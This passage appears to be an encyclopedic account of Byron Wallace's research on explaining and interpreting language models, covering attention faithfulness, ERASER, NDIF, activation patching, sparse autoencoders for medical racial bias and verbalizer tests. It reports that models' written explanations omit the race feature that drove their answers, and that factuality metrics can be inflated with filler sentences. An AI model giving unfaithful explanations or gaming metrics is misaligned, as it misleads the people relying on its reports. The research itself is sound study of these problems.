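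The bias model is too inaccurate to identify which trials are sound, since it misses more than half of those at low risk. It is better at ranking trials, and scores a low-risk trial above one that is not low-risk about 80 percent of the time, which is good enough to decide which trials a physician sees first. Wallace reports on his project website that the database also includes the Evidence Inference model's predictions for all trial reports in PubMed.

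### What attention weights are

By 2019 attention was a standard part of neural networks for language. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heat map, with the most heavily weighted words in the darkest color, and presented it as the reason for the model's output. Wallace had done so himself in earlier work. In *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), he and Sarthak Jain, also at Northeastern, tested whether such heat maps are faithful explanations, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the output. An explanation can be plausible, in that people find it convincing, without being faithful.

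In the models they studied, an encoder first turns each word *t* of a text into a list of numbers hₜ, called a hidden state. A small function then gives each hidden state a score sₜ, which may also depend on a question or a second sentence. The model converts the scores to positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to combine the hidden states into a prediction:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

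For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three words become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. θ is a list of weights learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability.

The heat map displays αₜ over a word, but αₜ applies to a hidden state. The main encoder in the study was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes the text in both directions, so each hidden state can carry information from every other word. A high weight on "waste" in a film review may therefore reflect information from elsewhere in the review.

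### Two tests of faithfulness

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient, which measures how much the output changes for a very small change in the input word, and leave-one-out, which measures how much it changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

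Their tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognizing diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about news articles and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average correlations for some of these tasks, with a range where the averages differed between categories. The last column gives the results for a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

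| Task | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simple encoder: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Whether a sentence follows | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

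Irrelevant words could have lowered these figures, because their order is mostly noise, but that noise should also have lowered the results for the simple encoder and the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was generally much higher. Jain and Wallace concluded that the LSTM's mixing of information between words was the likely cause. They did not treat gradients as the truth about a model, and they acknowledged that no one can say exactly how high the correlation should be.

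In the second test, Jain and Wallace checked whether different weights would have changed the prediction. They first shuffled the weights at random 100 times for each text while keeping the hidden states fixed. In many cases the output barely changed, even when one word had originally received a very high weight.

They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. They measured the change in prediction by total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. With two categories, it is simply the change in the probability of either one. They limited it to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. Within that limit, the search maximized the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the old and new weights:

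JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m), where m = (α + α′)/2

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets have no words in common.

For many texts in every data set, the search found weights with a high JSD. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones "was", yet the model gave the same 0.01 probability that the review was positive. This can happen because ŷ depends on the weighted average of θ · hₜ. If the encoder has spread the information that the review is negative over many hidden states, moving weight between them can leave ŷ almost unchanged.

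The main exception was diabetes. When the model had classified a patient as diabetic, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in those notes were such strong evidence that nothing else could replace them.

### The reply

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter of the Georgia Institute of Technology first objected in a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper in response to some of the points. Wiegreffe and Pinter then replied more fully in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the search for alternative weights.

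A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text and had not shown that any single trained model would produce them. Their search for alternative weights unsurprisingly succeeded, because an average film review has 179 words, each with its own weight, and only one number, the model's output, had to be preserved. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

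They checked whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On the two news-related classification tasks, F1 fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these tasks, since weights that barely affect performance are a poor test of whether attention explains it. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

Next they trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions on all texts while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. It minimized:

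TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here *a* is the adversary and *b* the original model, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on making their weights differ. On film reviews, one adversary matched the original's F1 of about 0.90 with an average JSD of 0.41. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that such models exist, but found that the weights were considerably harder to change than the original search had suggested.

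Finally, they used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews it scored 0.91 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.89 with weights it learned itself, 0.86 with equal weights and 0.70 with an adversary's. The adversary's weights were also much worse than the original's on diabetes, but just as good on anemia. The trained weights therefore usually carry information about which words matter for a task.

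That last test does not settle whether the weights are faithful, because weights can point a second model to useful words without showing how the first model reached its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that their results should give pause to anyone seeking a single faithful account in attention weights. They defended a more modest use of attention, as a plausible explanation whose quality people would have to judge. Jain and Wallace's warning against presenting a heat map as the reason for a prediction without further evidence still holds. Their title was too broad, since they had tested only a few kinds of attention and the simple encoder had done much better.

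The caution also applies to newer models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions that forbid a language model to use a particular word. When the model's tendency to use the word was strongest, the word received almost the same average attention whether the model went on to use it (0.011) or avoid it (0.012).

### ERASER

If attention weights are unreliable, researchers need a way to compare them with the alternatives. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven data sets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. One of them is Evidence Inference, which Jay DeYoung had worked on. The benchmark measures plausibility by how well a model's rationale matches the human one, and faithfulness with two scores.

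Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its original answer given the full text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that a film review is negative, and its rationale is the phrase "dull and far too long". Without the phrase, its confidence falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With only the phrase, its confidence is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because the model relied on those words, and low sufficiency, because it relied on little else.

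DeYoung and his co-authors removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and averaged the results for methods such as attention, which score every word instead of selecting a passage. They compared attention and gradients with LIME, which runs the model on many altered versions of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. The table shows comprehensiveness on four of the data sets, with random word scores as a baseline.

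| Data set | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Whether a sentence follows (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention was the weakest of the three methods on all four, and on fact checking it barely beat random scores. But on film reviews it matched the human rationales best. You would expect this pattern from an explanation that is more plausible than faithful. LIME's lead may be partly due to the test, because LIME also works by altering the text and recording the change in output.

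Deleting words can distort the test's results in other ways. A model trained on complete texts may lose confidence simply because a text with gaps is unlike those it was trained on, which would inflate comprehensiveness. Repetition can cause the opposite error. If the invented review also calls the film "tedious", the model may stay confident after the first phrase is deleted, even though it had used that phrase. ROAR, an earlier method for images, retrains the model after each deletion so that it can adapt to the gaps, but the retrained model's behavior may not explain the original's. DeYoung and colleagues kept the original model and described how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

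Some models avoid the need for such a test. In these models, one network selects passages and a second answers from those passages alone, so the rest of the text cannot affect the second network directly. On Evidence Inference, a pair of networks based on BERT, an early transformer model, reached an F1 of 0.71, while a similar pair of older networks scored 0.47. Users of such a model know which passages the second network used, but not why the first network chose them or how the second turned them into an answer.

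## Northeastern in the period of large language models: looking inside the models

In April 2026, Wallace's homepage listed him as associate dean for research and director of the bachelor's program in data science, as well as a professor. Much of his recent research examines what happens inside large language models, often with two Khoury colleagues, David Bau and Silvio Amir. Bau, a former Google engineer, studies the internal workings of neural networks. Amir had worked with Wallace on detecting sarcasm before he joined Northeastern.

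Part of the motivation for looking inside the models came from work with patient records. In October 2022 the National Institutes of Health funded Wallace and Geoffrey Young, of Brigham and Women's Hospital, to develop neural networks that summarize electronic health records, which consist largely of free-text notes, to help radiologists reach a diagnosis. In 2024 a team led by Hiba Ahsan of Northeastern, including Wallace, Young and Amir, published a study of language models that search a patient's notes for evidence of a suspected diagnosis. A physician using such a tool needs to know whether its answer is based on the patient's history or on something irrelevant, such as race.

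The wording of a request can also change a language model's answer. Wallace co-wrote a paper on this problem, *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*. The machine learning conference ICLR chose it as a spotlight paper in 2024, a distinction for the top 5 percent.

### Shared access to large models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. The attention heat maps that Jain and Wallace criticized in 2019 only display one set of internal numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often change such numbers and observe what happens to the output, which is a more direct test of the numbers' effect.

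Most of this work concerns transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes.

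Few university laboratories can run the largest models in a way that exposes these numbers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent still studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25 percent. Cost is one likely reason, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory to run.

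In 2024 the National Science Foundation gave Northeastern $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large models for many researchers to share. Bau leads it, and Wallace and Carla Brodley are among the co-principal investigators. In Northeastern Global News' *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence* (2024), Wallace explained his interest in the project, saying that before such systems are used in patient care, it is critical to understand "what information informs their outputs."

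A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with NNsight, a software library that turns the code into a graph of operations. Some links in the graph read values out of the model, and others write changed values back in. The NDIF server inserts these operations into a model it has already loaded and returns the results. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, three lines of code set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, and the model completes a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". NDIF now offers free remote access, but only to models whose developers have released the weights, which excludes ChatGPT and Gemini.

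### How several tokens become one word

Tokens are often poor units of meaning. Llama 2 7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east", and it uses two tokens for "Hawaii" but four for "hawaii". Yet models handle such words with little apparent difficulty. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson, Wallace and Bau (2024) looked for the point at which a model starts to treat a group of tokens as one item.

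The group trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a token from a hidden state. For example, a probe might predict the second token from the third token's hidden state at layer 5. If it succeeds, that hidden state still contains information about the second token in an easily readable form. They trained separate probes for every layer and for five positions, from three tokens back to one token ahead.

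For most tokens, the probes could identify the current and preceding tokens well into the network. But at the last token of a name, their accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers, as it did for both "Star" and "Wars" at the end of "Star Wars". In a test on 500 Wikipedia articles, the same drop occurred at the end of ordinary words made of several tokens. Feucht and colleagues called this erasure, and suggested that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole word or name.

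They then used erasure to search for the model's "implicit vocabulary", the groups of tokens it treats as single items. For a sequence of *n* tokens from position *p* to position *q*, the score is:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) · δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(*t*, *i*) is how far the probe's probability for the correct token at position *t* + *i* falls between layers 1 and 9. The sum covers every token *t* in the sequence and the two positions before it (*i* = −1 and −2). The sign s(*t*, *i*) is +1 if the erased token belongs to the sequence and −1 if it does not. The pair "g" and "ary" scores poorly because "g" also erases "Cal", which shows that the full item is "Calgary". A program scores every possible sequence in a document and keeps the highest-scoring ones that do not overlap.

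The method produced about 1,800 sequences from the Wikipedia articles for Llama 2 7B, and 44.9 percent of them were multi-token words or names. But it found less than 2 percent of all such words in the text. For Llama 3 8B, whose basic vocabulary has four times as many tokens, only 5 percent of about 900 sequences were words or names. Others were longer expressions such as "gold medalists". Feucht and colleagues could not tell how many of the remaining sequences were mistakes, because nobody has a correct list of a model's implicit vocabulary.

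The erasure is better established than the vocabulary, since it appeared in both models and in different kinds of text. Its interpretation is less certain because when a linear probe fails, the information may be gone, or the model may have stored it in a form the probe cannot read. The group also did not block the erasure to see whether the model then failed to represent the word's meaning.

### Where a model encodes a patient's gender and race

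Earlier research had found that GPT-4 exaggerates links between diseases and demographic groups. When researchers asked it to write short descriptions of patients with rheumatoid arthritis, 97 percent of the patients it described were women, compared with about 66 percent of actual patients. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, including Amir, Bau and Wallace, studied the same behavior in OLMo 7B Instruct, an open model whose activations they could change. Of the patients with multiple sclerosis that OLMo described, 94 percent were women, compared with about 76 percent of actual US patients.

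The group used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They first gave OLMo the sentence "The patient is Male" and recorded the MLP activations for the last word. They then asked for a patient with multiple sclerosis and, at one token and one layer, replaced the activations with the recorded ones. They measured the effect with a rewrite score:

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

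Here *p* is the probability that the model writes "Male" before the patch, and p* is the probability after it. If a patch raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.55, the score is 0.5, because the increase is half of the largest possible one.

The effect was concentrated at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name. Copying the activations there at their normal strength did little, but when the researchers at least doubled them, every generated patient was male. The text remained fluent, and in one published example the patient's history of high blood pressure and diabetes did not change.

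A patch taken from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer worked just as well, although the request never mentioned gender. It also worked outside medicine, removing the female pronouns from 25 of 26 sentences in which OLMo had used them for nurses, secretaries and other workers. A stronger patch changed the remaining sentence too.

Of the patients OLMo generated, 69 percent of those with sarcoidosis were Black and 74 percent of those with hepatitis B were Asian, compared with about 38 and 21 percent of US adults with these diseases. Race was harder to locate and change than gender. Patches had an effect both at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20, but no single layer gave the researchers as much control. Patching several neighboring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race is more spread out.

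Ahsan and colleagues then used patching to test a clinical judgment. They took 1,000 hospital notes on women with anxiety, removed references to gender, and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. OLMo answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with a female patch than with a male one, and 8.25 points more often with a Black patch than with a white one. These are averages over four wordings of the question, and the racial difference varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. When the researchers instead stated the patient's gender or race in the prompt, the differences were 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race.

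Because everything else in the note stayed the same, the patch caused the difference. A higher estimate is not necessarily an error, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women. The race patch was imperfect. When asked to state the patient's race, the model named the intended one in only 76 to 79 percent of outputs. The results come from one small model, and other models may encode demographics elsewhere.

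### Sparse autoencoders and racial bias

Patching requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also reveal associations they did not expect. An SAE is a second network that converts a model's hidden state into a much larger set of features, few of them active at once, and then reconstructs the hidden state from them. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can name.

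In September 2025 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that had also supported the token erasure study, awarded Wallace a grant for "Mechanistic Interpretability for Healthcare". It renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, and under this name it funded Ahsan and Wallace's *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025). They used existing SAEs with about 16,000 features to study two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

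The published labels for these features were often misleading in medicine. One feature labeled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new descriptions based on hospital notes.

To find features related to race, they gave the models discharge summaries from Black and white patients and trained a classifier to predict race from the models' features. Only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature represented references to African Americans. By itself, it ranked a Black patient's summary above a white patient's 63 percent of the time in the smaller model and 72 percent in the larger one, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

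In hospital notes, this feature responded to "African American" and to conditions relatively common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, a larger model from OpenAI.

A feature that responds to a word need not affect what the model writes. To test this, Ahsan and Wallace steered the models, meaning that they raised the feature artificially:

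z′ = z + α · z_max

Here *z* is the feature's original value, z_max is the highest value of any feature on that text, and α sets the strength. They then asked the models whether each of 500 hospital patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 points in the larger one.

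The models had to state the patient's race and explain their answers. No explanation gave race as a reason, even though the researchers had changed only the race feature. This is strong evidence that a written explanation can leave out what produced an answer. Wallace had studied the same gap between plausible and faithful explanations in his work on attention.

Ahsan and Wallace chose α partly because it produced many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. The figures therefore show what the feature can do when strongly amplified, not how much the models discriminate in ordinary use.

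### Where removing the feature helped

If raising a feature creates bias, setting the feature to zero might reduce that bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on invented patient descriptions, and compared it with telling the models to avoid stereotypes. The table gives the share of patients the models described as Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
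| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better each time, but it was much less effective on realistic tasks, in which the models judged a patient's risk of the same conditions from hospital notes or decided whether to give pain medication. The researchers wrote each case with a Black patient and with a white patient, then compared the logits, the raw scores behind "yes" and "no". For fibroids, the gap between versions was 0.51, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 1.7. The other gaps were between 0.15 and 0.20 in size. On pain medication, the smaller model favored Black patients and the larger one favored white patients.

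Setting seven to nine race features to zero left three of the five gaps unchanged and reduced the other two by only 0.05 and 0.03. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced four of the gaps. On cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected, so the model leaned toward "yes" for white patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggested that in complex cases, race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. Removing all of those features could also remove information a doctor needs. The SAE was therefore more useful for finding a suspicious association than for correcting it, and a plain instruction corrected it better on these tasks.

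Wallace described language models as black boxes in Northeastern Global News's coverage of the study. He said an SAE takes numbers that researchers do not understand and tries to "map that to human understandable concepts". Ahsan cautioned that asking a model for unbiased answers helps but does not guarantee them.

### Can one model describe another?

SAE features still need labels. Some researchers have proposed a more convenient approach, in which a second language model, the verbalizer, receives the activations of a target model and describes them in plain language. A user could then ask the verbalizer what information the target holds. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), with Wallace as senior author, tested whether the answers come from the target's activations. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference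 ICML in 2026.

Li and colleagues examined two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activations for one token into an untrained verbalizer, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts those for a whole text into a verbalizer trained to answer questions about them. In a common test, the target model reads a text about, for example, the United States, and the verbalizer is asked for the country's currency. The researchers gave the same verbalizer model the question and the original text instead of the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the model answered 64 percent of the questions correctly, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38 percent correctly. A verbalizer can therefore pass this test without revealing anything about the target model beyond the text that model received.

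The group needed facts that only the target had learned, so they invented people, each with a country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names. In a second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third they made up the names and attributes entirely. The table shows how often each method gave the correct country.

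| Method | Stereotypical | Shuffled | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no activations | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| LIT | 72% | 3% | 0% |

LIT seemed to work well when a name was enough to guess the country, but failed otherwise. On the made-up people, both methods scored zero for all six attributes, although the target model had learned the facts.

Li and colleagues then taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer instead and gave it activations from a target that had not been trained on them. A faithful description should have scored zero, but the methods gave the "correct" answer 12 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of possibilities, but none could have come from facts stored in the target.

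The tests used models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly short factual questions, so larger verbalizers might do better. Li and colleagues still considered the approach promising, but asked researchers to test it on facts stored in the target model and not in the verbalizer.

### Spin, shortcuts and slop

Wallace also co-wrote several studies that judge models by their outputs. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), with Hye Sun Yun, Iain Marshall and others, returned to clinical trial reports, whose abstracts sometimes contain spin that makes a treatment sound better than the results justify. Spin influenced all 22 language models tested more than it influenced human experts, though suitable instructions reduced the effect.

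*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), written with Chantal Shaib and others, found that models can associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a topic and respond to the pattern instead of the meaning. For example, a model may answer "France" to a nonsensical question about Paris because the question has the same grammar as a real one. The conference NeurIPS selected the paper as a spotlight, a distinction given to about the top 4 percent of 21,575 submissions, according to Wallace's homepage.

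Automatic checks on generated text can have the same weakness. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Sanjana Ramprasad and Wallace tested metrics meant to measure whether a summary is faithful to its source. They could raise most of the scores by adding harmless sentences that corrected no errors. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Wallace and colleagues interviewed experts to define "slop", the popular term for low-quality AI writing. Readers partly disagreed about which texts were slop, but their judgments correlated with more specific qualities, such as coherence and relevance.
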